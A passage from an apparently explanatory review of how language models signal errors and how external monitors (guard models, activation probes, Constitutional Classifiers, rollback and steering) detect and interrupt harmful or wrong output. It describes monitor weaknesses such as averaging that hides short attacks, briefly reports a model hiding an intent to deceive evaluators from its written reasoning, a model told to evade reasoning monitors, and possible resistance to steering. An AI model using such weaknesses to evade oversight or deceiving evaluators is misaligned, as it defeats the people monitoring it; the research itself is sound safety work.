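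There may also be a selection effect. A restart counted as successful only if the last attempt scored higher than the first, so the 447 cases had already turned out well. The researchers did not require this of the continuations of the ready-made passages. A fairer comparison would include the failed restarts. Without that comparison, the gap is only suggestive evidence that the model actively resists the steering.

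Any such resistance could hinder developers who use steering to make a model safer. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model can't tell a helpful intervention from a harmful one, so it could resist both.

### Teaching the phrase without the skill

The smaller Llama-3.1-8B rarely restarted, so the researchers tried to teach it to. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write sample answers that each contained an off-topic passage, an admission of the mistake and then a proper answer. In one, an explanation of how to add fractions turned into a discussion of Roman aqueducts. They trained the model only on the text from the admission onwards, so that it would learn to correct itself but not to go off topic. They mixed these examples with normal answers in different proportions.

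The model restarted more often under steering when the training data contained more of these examples, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. The self-monitoring prompt had also made the larger model restart more often without making its restarts more effective.

One explanation is that the model learned to write the phrase without getting better at recognising what was wrong. Another is that it recognised the problem but couldn't do better while the steering continued, in which case training wouldn't raise the success rate however well the model monitored itself. The researchers tried only one training method on one small model. They also didn't steer the model during training, though doing so might have taught it to cope with the disturbance.

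### Does "wait" mean that the model has found an error?

Models trained to reason at length before answering write "wait" even when nobody steers them. Kou, Hou and colleagues found the word 36 times in one solution by a version of OLMo-3 (*Inherited, Not Invented*, 2026). Many people took it as a sign that models had discovered during reinforcement learning how to check their work. In this case, reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right final answer.

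Kou and colleagues traced where the word "wait" comes from by counting it in models at different stages of training. In 18 cases, developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that hardly ever wrote "wait". The models' maths scores rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still almost never used the word. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that had also rarely used it began to do so after training on reasoning written out by other models. In OLMo-3, the word went from 0.04 to 4.03 uses per thousand tokens during a stage of training whose data included such reasoning.

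So most models seem to pick up "wait" from examples, as they do other habits of style. One model learned to begin its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. But a word learned from examples can still carry information. People also learn "wait" from others, and they use it to stop when something is wrong.

The researchers tested whether the model writes "wait" in response to errors. They wrote two versions of the beginning of each solution, one correct and one with a single arithmetic error. They then let the model continue from each version and checked whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences.

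| OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" with no error |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% |

The model wrote "wait" far more often after an error, so the word isn't just decoration. But it also wrote it after about a quarter of the correct beginnings. The researchers summarised how well the word separates the two cases with a standard measure from signal detection theory:

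d′ = z(rate after an error) − z(rate with no error)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of zero means that the word carries no information about errors. d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29 with training. A related measure showed that the model had also become more likely to write the word in general.

The share of "waits" that follow an error depends on how common errors are. If half of the beginnings contain an error, as in the test, about 74% of the trained model's "waits" follow one. If only one in ten does, the figure is about 24%, compared with 21% before reinforcement learning. So in mostly correct text, the training makes the model catch many more errors, but each "wait" is only slightly more likely to follow one.

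The test also doesn't show how the model finds the error. The researchers wrote the error into the text, so the model could find it by reading, just as Llama-3.3-70B could restart after reading an off-topic prefix. The test covers only arithmetic errors, which the model can check by redoing the calculation. It can't check a wrong birth year that way unless another date in the text conflicts with it.

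The internal state that leads a model to write "wait" also influences how it reasons next. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found a small set of features, active just before "wait", that raise or lower its probability. When they changed the activity of these features, the model might start again, recall something it knew, express uncertainty or double-check a result, depending on the feature, but only some of these continuations correct anything.

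The timing of "wait" also suggests that it has several uses. *Oops, Wait* (2026) looks at the moment in a chain of reasoning when the probability of the answer suddenly jumps. Some "waits" come before the jump, when the model reconsiders its approach or explores an alternative. Others come after it, when the model rechecks an answer it has already settled on, using phrases such as "let me double-check".

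Much of this second checking may be unnecessary. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports that words like "wait" can lead models into redundant verification, and that models reason more efficiently without them. Kou and colleagues trained a small maths model on 512 solutions full of sentences beginning with "Wait", until it used the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. With reinforcement learning, its accuracy then rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and "wait" no longer appeared at all in a sample of more than three million tokens. Almost half of the earlier solutions had been cut short by a length limit, which could have favoured shorter answers without the word, but the word also vanished almost entirely under a much longer limit.

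The disappearance of "wait" doesn't prove that the model had stopped checking, since a model can correct its course without announcing it. Frequent use of the word doesn't prove that checking has increased, either. Some monitoring programs read a model's reasoning and treat words such as "wait" as signs of doubt. Kou and colleagues recommend measuring how often the word follows an error and how often it appears for no reason in the exact version of the model that the program will read, because further training can change both rates.

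## Can a second process watch the model as it writes?

A separate program can watch a model's writing whether or not the model can do so itself. Companies already run such programs alongside their chat systems, mostly to catch harmful replies rather than factual mistakes. The program can read the reply as it appears, the reasoning the model writes before its reply, or the activations inside the network. What it reads largely determines how much it costs to run, how soon it detects a problem and what it misses.

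### Reading the text as it appears

A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether text is safe. Most guard models judge a finished reply, but the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one, Qwen3Guard-Stream, that judges each token as it arrives. The software sends the user's prompt to the guard and the chat model at the same time. If the guard accepts the prompt, the chat model starts writing, and the software forwards every new token to the guard, which labels it safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. The software can stop the reply at any point.

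This takes a lot of computation because the guard has to run its own network on every token. *AERIC* (2026), a paper on monitors that need less computation, tested guards on the same graphics processor as an 8-billion-parameter model writing replies of up to 64 tokens. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream made the replies take 79% longer. ShieldGemma and WildGuard, which were designed for finished text, made them take 159% and 217% longer when they reread the reply after every eight tokens. A provider could run the guard on separate hardware so that the chat model doesn't have to wait, but it would still have to pay for the computation, and the guard could fall behind.

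Some newer guards read the prompt as well as the reply, because some harm is clear only when the two are read together. For factual errors, a guard model can recognise that "1816" is wrong only if it has learned the right year. A program could look the year up instead. Existing fact-checking systems split a text into separate claims, search for evidence on each one and then judge it. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that one sentence can produce tens of claims that each need several searches, which is too slow for live use. But a lookup can catch a wrong year that the model firmly learned in training, because the evidence comes from outside the model.

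### Reading the written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, a program that reads the reasoning can act before the user sees any of the answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely released model, describes monitors that read the full record of the model's work inside the company, including its written reasoning. OpenAI now also monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever anyone outside the company uses Astra with tools. It says this has a "significant compute cost" but doesn't give a figure.

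OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

Written reasoning leaves things out even when a model isn't trying to hide anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could work out how many legs a spider has without writing the word "spider", and a model planning a biography may not mention the year of birth until it writes the sentence. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a more worrying case from Anthropic's research, where a model's intention to deceive a suspected evaluator appeared in its activations but never in its written reasoning. The method that revealed this takes a lot of computation and reads only one layer at a time. A probe takes much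 less computation because it only has to produce a number.

### How to build a probe

Obeso and colleagues built probes to detect hallucinated entities, such as made-up names, dates and citations. They chose entities over whole claims because an entity has a clear first and last token. Software often has to wait until the end of a sentence to identify a claim.

The researchers first collected text that was likely to contain errors. They took 2,280 fact-seeking prompts from an existing set called LongFact and added about ten times as many, including questions about famous people, court cases and scientific topics. They told each model to give as many specific details as possible.

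Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then marked the entities in each reply and looked for evidence on each one. The researchers counted an entity as hallucinated if Claude found the evidence didn't support it or was insufficient. Each token received the label of its entity, and tokens outside any entity counted as normal.

These labels contain many mistakes. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. The researchers also inserted 904 errors into passages based on Wikipedia. The labelling process found 729 of them (81%) but wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. A probe trained on such labels learns some of their mistakes, and tests that use the same labels can't measure its accuracy exactly.

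The researchers then recorded the model's activations at every token, in a layer about 95% of the way up the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, this is layer 30 of 32, and each recording contains 4,096 numbers. A linear probe combines them into one score:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the recording at one token, w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the result into the estimated probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. The probe has only 4,097 numbers to learn.

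Training adjusts these numbers until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. A label applies to a whole entity, even when only part of it is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the last two digits. If the probe had to give every token in the phrase a high score, it might learn to treat "born" as a sign of error. The researchers therefore trained on every token at first, then gradually shifted the emphasis to the highest-scoring token in each entity. One high score is then enough for a hallucinated entity, but a correct entity must have low scores on all its tokens.

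Finally, the operator sets a threshold, the score above which the software raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms. To compare methods fairly, Obeso and colleagues set each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the correct entities.

The probe can now score new tokens as the model writes them. In the Lovelace biography, the score for "6" comes from the pass that takes "6" as input, so the sampler has already drawn the wrong digit. But the software gets the score before it draws the next token. If it delays its display by one token, it can raise the alarm before the user sees the complete year.

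### How well the probe finds made-up details

Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with three measures of the model's uncertainty. Entropy measures how widely the next-token probabilities are spread, and perplexity measures how unlikely the sampled tokens were. Semantic entropy measures how much the model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. AUROC is again the chance that a hallucinated entity gets a higher score than a correct one, and "found" is the share of hallucinated entities detected at a false positive rate of 10%.

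| Method | Long answers: AUROC | Long answers: found | Trivia: AUROC | Trivia: found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 | 50% |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.84 | 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 86% |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 | 95% |

The uncertainty measures do better on trivia, where each question has one short answer, than on long answers, where many continuations may be equally good. The difference is clearer in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Entropy slightly outperformed the linear probe on trivia (0.94 to 0.92), but the probe was well ahead on long answers (0.85 to 0.74).

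The last row of the table uses LoRA, a method that adds a small number of trainable weights to the network's layers. LoRA improves detection but, unlike an ordinary linear probe, also changes the model it monitors. Obeso and colleagues reduced this side effect by penalising changes to the model's output. With a suitable penalty, the 8-billion-parameter model's output stayed almost the same and the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.89.

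Even the best of these probes makes many mistakes. Suppose a biography contains 50 entities and 5 of them are wrong. At the rates in the table, the LoRA probe would flag three or four of the wrong ones and four or five of the 45 correct ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for general use. In a test on short factual questions, the software replaced an answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. It could substantially reduce wrong answers only by also replacing about half of the correct ones.

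Probes trained on entities can also miss errors in how real things are related. If the biography called Lovelace Lord Byron's niece instead of his daughter, both people would be real and only the relationship would be wrong. But the linear probe also reached an AUROC of 0.86 on maths problems, which contain no such entities, so it may detect signs of error more generally. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes capture only shallow patterns and replaces them with small neural networks.

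### Does the probe have inside information?

The probe reads the writer's own activations, but it may detect little about how the writer produced the text. Obeso and colleagues gave one model's text to a second model and used the second model's probe to look for errors. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe judged its own model's text.

Most of what the probe detects is therefore available to any similar network that reads the same text. This is unsurprising because anyone with the text and the weights can compute the same activations.

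What the network has learned also limits the probe. Probes on larger models did better on every text, and all the probes found errors more easily in text by smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may not know enough to verify what a larger one writes. Similarly, if a model has firmly learned the wrong year, its own probe may have nothing to detect. The probe was trained on labels that came from web searches, but it learned only which activations tend to accompany errors, and it can't look anything up when it runs.

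The main advantage of reading the writer's own activations is therefore cost, since the network has already computed them.

### Monitoring in the same pass

*AERIC* makes this advantage a requirement. It calls a monitor "same-pass" if its decision at each token uses only numbers that are already available: the writer's activations, a stored summary of the writer's activations on the prompt, and the monitor's own earlier scores. The monitor can't run the writer's network again or call a separate guard. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe meets this condition when it reads the writer's own activations, but not when another model has to read the text first.

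The AERIC monitor looks for harm that isn't obvious from the wording, such as a polite reply that drifts towards dangerous medical advice. It calculates three scores from the activations in one of the upper layers:

- The hazard score, f, estimates whether harmful text is about to begin.
- The support score, c, looks for signs that the reply is safe and supportive, even if the subject is distressing.
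- The drift score, r, compares the current activations with those on the prompt, and rises when the difference resembles that of unsafe replies to the same prompt.

The monitor combines them as

g = f − αc + βr

where α and β set the influence of the second and third scores. The hazard score is unusual because it is a forecast. Its training data marks the start of each harmful passage, and a token counts as positive if such a passage begins there or within the next 16 tokens. A program that reads only the text has to wait for the harm to become visible. A forecast of this kind requires a reply to have a direction that the activations reveal early, so it couldn't predict a chance draw such as "6".

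The three scores depend on only 387 trained numbers, and the monitor increased the time to write a reply by 2.3%, compared with 79% for Qwen3Guard-Stream in the same test. Its accuracy was similar or slightly better:

| Monitor | Conversations: AUROC | Personal advice: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC, hazard score only | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| AERIC, hazard and support scores | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| AERIC, all three scores | 0.71 | 0.86 |
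| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.68 | 0.82 |

The support score made the biggest difference, especially on advice, where firm but safe guidance can look hazardous. The advantage over the guard is less certain, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two monitors overlap on both test sets. These results use each monitor's score at the end of the reply, so they don't show how early each one would have raised an alarm.

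A separate test measured this with 320 harmful requests, which the experimenters told the writing model to answer directly. AERIC raised an alarm within 64 tokens for 64% of the requests, compared with 11% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. But the experimenters had set AERIC's threshold so that up to 10% of safe replies in a calibration set could trigger it, while Qwen3Guard-Stream used its built-in settings. Some of the difference may exist because AERIC's threshold allowed more false alarms. AERIC had also raised an alarm for 58% of the requests by the eighth token, so much of its signal probably came from the prompt rather than the reply.

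### How false alarms add up

A live monitor makes a new decision at every token, so it has many chances to be wrong. In the comparison of streaming guards in *NExT-Guard* (2026), one alarm anywhere is enough to count the whole reply as unsafe. If q is the false positive rate per token and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tokens would interrupt about 39% of harmless 500-token replies (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). For 2,000-token replies, the figure rises to 86%. To keep it at 1% for 500-token replies, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in every 50,000 tokens.

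The 10% false-alarm rate in Obeso and colleagues' comparison is too high for stopping a reply at the first alarm. By the same calculation, a biography with 45 correct entities would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm.

Real errors aren't independent, because neighbouring tokens share much of their context and a phrase that misleads the monitor can trigger several alarms in a row. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token, the chance of at least one false alarm in 500 tokens is 39% if errors are independent, but it would be about 10% if false alarms always came in runs of five. Developers therefore have to measure the rate per reply as well as the rate per token to predict how often a monitor will interrupt people.

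### What smoothing over tokens does

One way to reduce false alarms is to combine the scores of several tokens before comparing them with the threshold. AERIC uses an exponential moving average:

m(t) = 0.3 · g(t) + 0.7 · m(t−1)

Here g(t) is the score at the current token and m(t−1) is the average through the previous token. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the score is normally 0. A single token with a score of 5 raises the average only to 1.5, so there is no alarm. If the score instead rises to 3 and stays there, the average rises to 0.9, 1.5, 2.0 (just below the threshold) and then 2.3, which triggers an alarm at the fourth token. Smoothing keeps an isolated spike from triggering an alarm but delays the response to a real problem by a few tokens.

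In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) smoothed the scores of a probe that Anthropic developed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They averaged scores over 16 tokens during training. When the probe ran live, they used a moving average so the software had to store only one number between tokens.

They also had to deal with labels that applied to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless words, but only one becomes harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared beginning, since the same words are labelled "harmful" in one conversation and "harmless" in the other. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the positions where the probe's smoothed score was highest, so the probe could treat the beginning as harmless and react only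 when the harmful part arrived. Smoothing and weighting each made the probe better at detecting attacks, and the combination worked best.

Smoothing suits this task because harmful instructions usually continue over many tokens. It works less well for a wrong date, where the only sign of an error may be a high score at the token "6". Averaging that score with those of 15 normal tokens could hide it, so Obeso and colleagues use the highest score within each entity.

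How a monitor combines scores matters even more with very long texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested several methods on requests for help with cyberattacks. They studied only prompts, not replies in progress, but both involve the same problem of combining many token scores. Some prompts contained a request buried in computer code, and the harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

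| How the probe combines token scores | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest single-token scores | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over any ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores over the whole prompt almost completely hides a short attack. Using the highest single-token scores catches every attack, but with so many tokens, some harmless ones will score highly by chance. Ten-token windows gave the best balance here. The probes also differed in other ways, such as whether they weighted some tokens more than others, so the way they combined scores doesn't explain all the differences in their results.

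### Probes and classifiers in production

The first version of Anthropic's safeguard used separate language models to read the prompt and the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that these models added 23.7% to the cost of running the chat model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 extra refusals) in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation required by combining a probe with a larger classifier. The probe reads activations from every layer of the chat model at each token. By their formula for estimating computation, such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B would need about 262,000 operations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the software sends the conversation to the classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that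 reads both the prompt and the reply. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%).

This arrangement allows the probe to raise many more false alarms than users would tolerate, because each alarm only leads to a second check. In a month-long test on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, but the system refused only 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so the system's false alarm rate is at most 0.05%. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.05% per 500-token reply would require a false positive rate of one in a million tokens.

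The researchers also paid people to look for ways around the safeguards. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
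| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, a very large reduction. The improvement in security is less certain, because the last two rows are based on five vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts and one in 198,000.

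Anthropic also says the refusal rate is 87% lower than the original system's, based on the earlier figure of 0.38%. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, the system with separate classifiers refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the reduction was about a third. The two lower refusal rates in the table, 0.036% and 0.038%, belong to systems without a probe, so adding the probe saved computation but did not reduce refusals.

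Combining the probe with a classifier also improved detection, because the two tended to make different mistakes. In a test on about 7,000 stored attacks, the probe and a small classifier together missed fewer than either did alone. But on its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifiers did.

Google also uses probes in production to detect cyberattack requests in Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues report that their work informed those probes. Their best probes were about as accurate as a separate language model at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Accuracy was higher still when the software sent the language model the 8% of cases in which the probe was least certain, although the margins of error were wide. When setting the threshold for raising an alarm, the researchers counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed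 attack, because real attacks are rare.

Neither company's results show that probes can reliably detect factual errors in ordinary writing. Their probes detect narrow kinds of harm that tend to affect many tokens, and a larger classifier can check the uncertain cases. A monitor for wrong dates would have to work across every subject and detect an error in a single digit, and checking its uncertain cases might require a web search.

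### Where the reading goes

In all of these systems, the monitor's score goes to software outside the network. The software can stop the reply, send it for another check or delete recent tokens, but the writing model doesn't receive the score. If the software does nothing, the model's next pass uses the same token and the same cache whether the probe gave "1816" a score of 0.02 or 0.98. The probe can give the operator good reason to think the year is wrong, but the model continues the biography without that information. As future work, Cunningham and colleagues suggest feeding classifier signals into the sampling process.

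## What happens when the watcher can change the text?

A monitor that can change the text forms a loop with the model it watches. Software reads a signal, such as a probability or an activation, and either intervenes or lets the model continue. After an intervention, the model continues from the altered text, and the next signal comes from that text too. Intervening on a false alarm can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

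### What reaches the model

Software can intervene in five main ways, most of which give the model no information about the problem.

| Intervention | Effect on the text | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the reply | It ends at the last token | Nothing, because there are no more passes |
| Hold text in a buffer | The user reads it late or never | Nothing new, though the held text stays in the context |
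| Adjust a hidden state | The probabilities of the next token change | Altered activations, with no explanation |
| Roll back | Recent tokens disappear | Nothing, because the context is the same as before those tokens |
| Insert a note | The context gains some words | The note, which later passes read like any other text |

Only the note gives the model an explicit message. If the software adds "check the year of birth" after "1816" in the Lovelace biography, every later pass can use that information. An adjusted hidden state is a borderline case, because an adjustment in a middle layer leaves traces in the key-value cache that some models can report, though unreliably.

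A rollback removes both the error and the evidence of it, so after the software deletes "6", the network computes the same probabilities at "181" as before. If "6" had a probability of 20%, a second draw has an 80% chance of avoiding it. But if the model has learned the wrong year and gives "6" a probability of 90%, a second draw will probably repeat the mistake. To prevent this, the software also has to ban the token, adjust a hidden state, or make some other change.

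Rollback is already routine in speculative decoding, a method for speeding up generation. *A Survey on Parallel Text Generation* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small model drafts several tokens and a larger one checks them all in a single pass. The software keeps the draft up to the first token that fails, replaces that token and discards the rest. The check only compares the draft with the larger model's own probabilities and does not test whether the text is true.

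### Intervening before the draw

Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time*, try to prevent errors by acting before the sampler draws a token. Their method, SRGen, measures the entropy, or spread, of the next-token probabilities:

H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i)

SRGen intervenes when the entropy is more than four standard deviations above its average over the previous 25 tokens. If that average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the threshold is 1.1. If the model assigns the last digit of Lovelace's birth year a 60% probability of being "5", 20% of being "6" and 2.5% of being each of the other eight digits, the entropy is about 1.37, so SRGen intervenes.

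It then pauses generation and computes a correction vector, δ, which it adds to the network's final hidden state just before the network turns that state into token scores. The vector starts at zero, and the software adjusts it in three small steps to reduce

L = (1 − λ) · L(context) + λ · H(next token)

The first term measures how badly the network would predict the text so far if the software had added the same vector at every earlier position. The second rewards a more confident choice of the next token. Without the first term, the correction could push the model towards common words that don't fit the context. The setting λ balances the two terms. The software discards the vector once the next token is drawn.

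Because the correction comes after the last layer, it leaves no trace in the cache, and the model has no information that anything intervened.

SRGen also has no outside source of facts. Making the model more confident will probably help if "5" leads by 60% to 20%, but it will probably make the wrong year more likely if "6" leads.

The method often improved results on maths competitions. Averaged over five runs on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved from 49.3% to 61.3%, or 3.6 more problems per run, and the larger Qwen3-32B improved from 76.7% to 82.7%. Across four models, the gains were smaller on graduate-level science questions (1.3 to 2.2 points) and programming (0.6 to 1.9 points).

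On 100 problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, SRGen took 17% longer than ordinary generation and produced about 11% more tokens. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites a finished draft, more than doubled the time. However, SRGen needs access to the network's hidden states, so it won't work through an interface that returns only text.

These accuracy gains are net of any correct answers SRGen spoiled. Mu and colleagues argue that SRGen leaves correct solutions intact, because the share of problems the model could solve at least once in many attempts was about the same with SRGen as without it. But this is weak evidence, since SRGen could spoil some correct attempts at a problem and the model could still solve it in others.

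The method intervened most often at function words such as "the", "so", "but" and "perhaps". High entropy is therefore a better sign that the model is choosing between possible continuations than that it has made a mistake.

### A sudden change of direction

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback*, look for errors in the residual stream. At each step, their software compares the direction of the stream at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, about halfway up the network, with its direction one token earlier:

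c(t) = h(t) · h(t−1) / (‖h(t)‖ ‖h(t−1)‖)

A value of 1 means that the two states point the same way, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. The alarm goes off only when c falls below −0.6 and the entropy, estimated from the same layer, exceeds 2.5. The entropy condition is included because sharp reversals also occur at predictable tokens such as punctuation.

When both conditions hold, the software discards the newest token and its cache entries, adds a steering vector at layer 16, and runs the pass again. In one example, the model had to factor x² − 5x + 6 and began to write (x − 2)(x + 3). At that point c was −0.71 and the entropy was 2.8. After the intervention, the model wrote the correct answer, (x − 2)(x − 3).

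Gupta and Kumar prepared the steering vectors by running the model on 1,000 training problems. For each wrong solution, they took the state at the first reversal and subtracted it from the state at the same step of a correct solution. They reduced these differences to 142 directions. During generation, the software picks the direction most similar to the current state. Their justification for this choice is weak, because their derivation shows that the best vector points from the current state towards the correct one. The software doesn't have the correct state, so it uses the current state instead.

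Reported accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 28.8% to 44.0%, as the model solved 80 problems it had previously missed and missed 4 it had previously solved. Taking the most common answer from 16 separate attempts gave 36.2%. Prompting the model to verify each step and write "CORRECTION" if it found an error lowered accuracy from 28.8% to 19.8%.

On 200 separate problems, the detector missed 110 of the 150 that the model got wrong. It raised an alarm on 51 problems in total, including 11 that the model would have answered correctly without help. These counts are based on final answers, so they don't show whether an alarm came at the token where the reasoning went wrong. If the mistake was earlier, deleting one token wouldn't remove it.

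The token counts raise a more serious doubt. The method used an average of 752 tokens per problem, while each of the 16 separate attempts used about 254. The software rolled back only 1.61 times per problem on average, and each rollback deleted one token, so rollbacks can't explain the difference of about 500 tokens. The solutions may have become much longer after the steering, and more written working could raise accuracy by itself. Adding random vectors at the same moments, and comparing solutions of similar length, would help separate these explanations.

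The best layer for detecting errors wasn't the best for correcting them. Layer 14 separated right answers from wrong ones better than layer 16 (AUROC of 0.718 against 0.652), but intervening at layer 14 gave an accuracy of only 29.2%. Gupta and Kumar conclude that developers should choose the layer by how well corrections work. However, they built their steering vectors from layer 16, so the vectors may have been a poor fit for layer 14.

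The benefit was also limited outside MATH-500. Accuracy on easier school maths rose from 79.8% to 81.6%, and the score on 60 harder AIME problems stayed at five. On a small programming test, the gain was only about one problem in 50.

### Why surprise is a poor alarm

Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) show why a simpler monitor, which raises an alarm whenever the model writes tokens less likely than expected, doesn't work well (*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning*).

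Let ℓ be the log-probability of the token that the sampler draws. It is always zero or negative, and lower values mean a more surprising token. Some positions are naturally more uncertain than others, so a sensible monitor would compare ℓ with its expected value. The sampler draws token i with probability p(i), so the average of ℓ over all possible draws is

Σ p(i) ln p(i) = −H

The difference between the actual and expected log-probability is therefore

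D = ℓ − (−H) = ℓ + H

and its average is always zero.

Suppose only two digits can follow "181": "5" with probability 90% and "6" with probability 10%. The entropy is about 0.33. If the sampler draws "5", D is −0.11 + 0.33, or about +0.22. If it draws "6", D is −2.30 + 0.33, or about −1.98. The average is 0.9 × 0.22 − 0.1 × 1.98 = 0.

Now suppose the model has learned the wrong year and gives "6" 90% and "5" 10%. Drawing "6" gives a D of +0.22, drawing "5" gives −1.98, and the average is again zero. This time the correct digit, "5", looks suspicious. The calculation doesn't depend on which year is true, so adding up D over a long text produces no steady trend for a monitor to detect, whether the model tends to be right or wrong.

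A single very low value can still indicate an unlucky draw, but unlikely tokens also appear in good text, as often as their probabilities predict. D also misses a common failure of small models, in which the model repeats itself with growing confidence. Each token then has a probability close to 1, so ℓ and H both approach zero and the monitor flags nothing.

The result holds when the software samples from the same probabilities it uses to compute D. It doesn't apply to entropy alone, which SRGen uses, because entropy doesn't average to zero. Entropy can therefore carry information about errors, though it is also low when the model is stuck in a loop and assigns high probability to each repeated token.

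### Adding up signs of trouble

Ettifouri and colleagues instead combine several signals in a controller called MGT-B. It examines 64-token windows that start every 32 tokens, and gives each one a weighted score based on the entropy, the log-probabilities, sudden changes in entropy, repeated sequences of six to eight tokens, and any rise in confidence when a sequence repeats. The two repetition signals account for 55% of the weight.

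The controller then compares the score with reference scores from windows at a similar position in other solutions:

q = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (number of reference scores + 1)

If 4 of 99 reference windows scored at least as high, q is 0.05. A low q means an unusual window, and the controller converts it into a factor, e, that gets larger as q gets smaller. It adds the logarithm of this factor to a running total:

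S(j) = max(0, S(j−1)) + ln e(j)

This works like CUSUM (cumulative sum), a statistical method from the 1950s for detecting a change in a sequence. Under the paper's formula for e, a typical window with a q of 0.5 lowers the total by about 0.58, while one with a q of 0.01 raises it by about 1.69. The max function keeps the total from falling below zero, so a long normal passage can't cancel out later signs of trouble.

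On MATH-500, the alarm went off when the total reached 11.43. Starting from zero, it would take seven consecutive windows with a q of 0.01, covering 256 tokens in all, to reach that total. The controller can therefore detect a solution that keeps repeating itself, but it would almost certainly miss one wrong digit in a biography.

After an alarm, the software goes back to roughly where the total last began to build up, then another 64 tokens back. It restores the text, the cache and the monitor's records to that point. The model then continues at a temperature of 0.6, with a penalty on repeated tokens and a ban on the suspicious sequences. The software doesn't insert a note, so the model has no record of the abandoned attempt.

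The researchers tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, compressed to run on modest hardware. They ran the 500 problems three times, for 1,500 solutions. Accuracy rose from 54.73% to 56.40%, and the model sampled 5.14% more tokens. The final text was only 0.29% longer because rollbacks deleted most of the extra tokens, so its length understates how much more the model generated.

The controller intervened in 339 solutions. It turned 53 wrong answers into correct ones and 28 correct answers into wrong ones. The other 258 answers stayed right or stayed wrong. The number of solutions that ran out of space before finishing also rose, from 2 to 18.

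A control that intervened at random points scored 54.60%, about the same as no intervention. This suggests that the timing of the alarms helped, although the control intervened less than half as often. The researchers also varied the repair in one of the three runs:

| Method | Accuracy | Sampled tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 55.2% | 4,333 |
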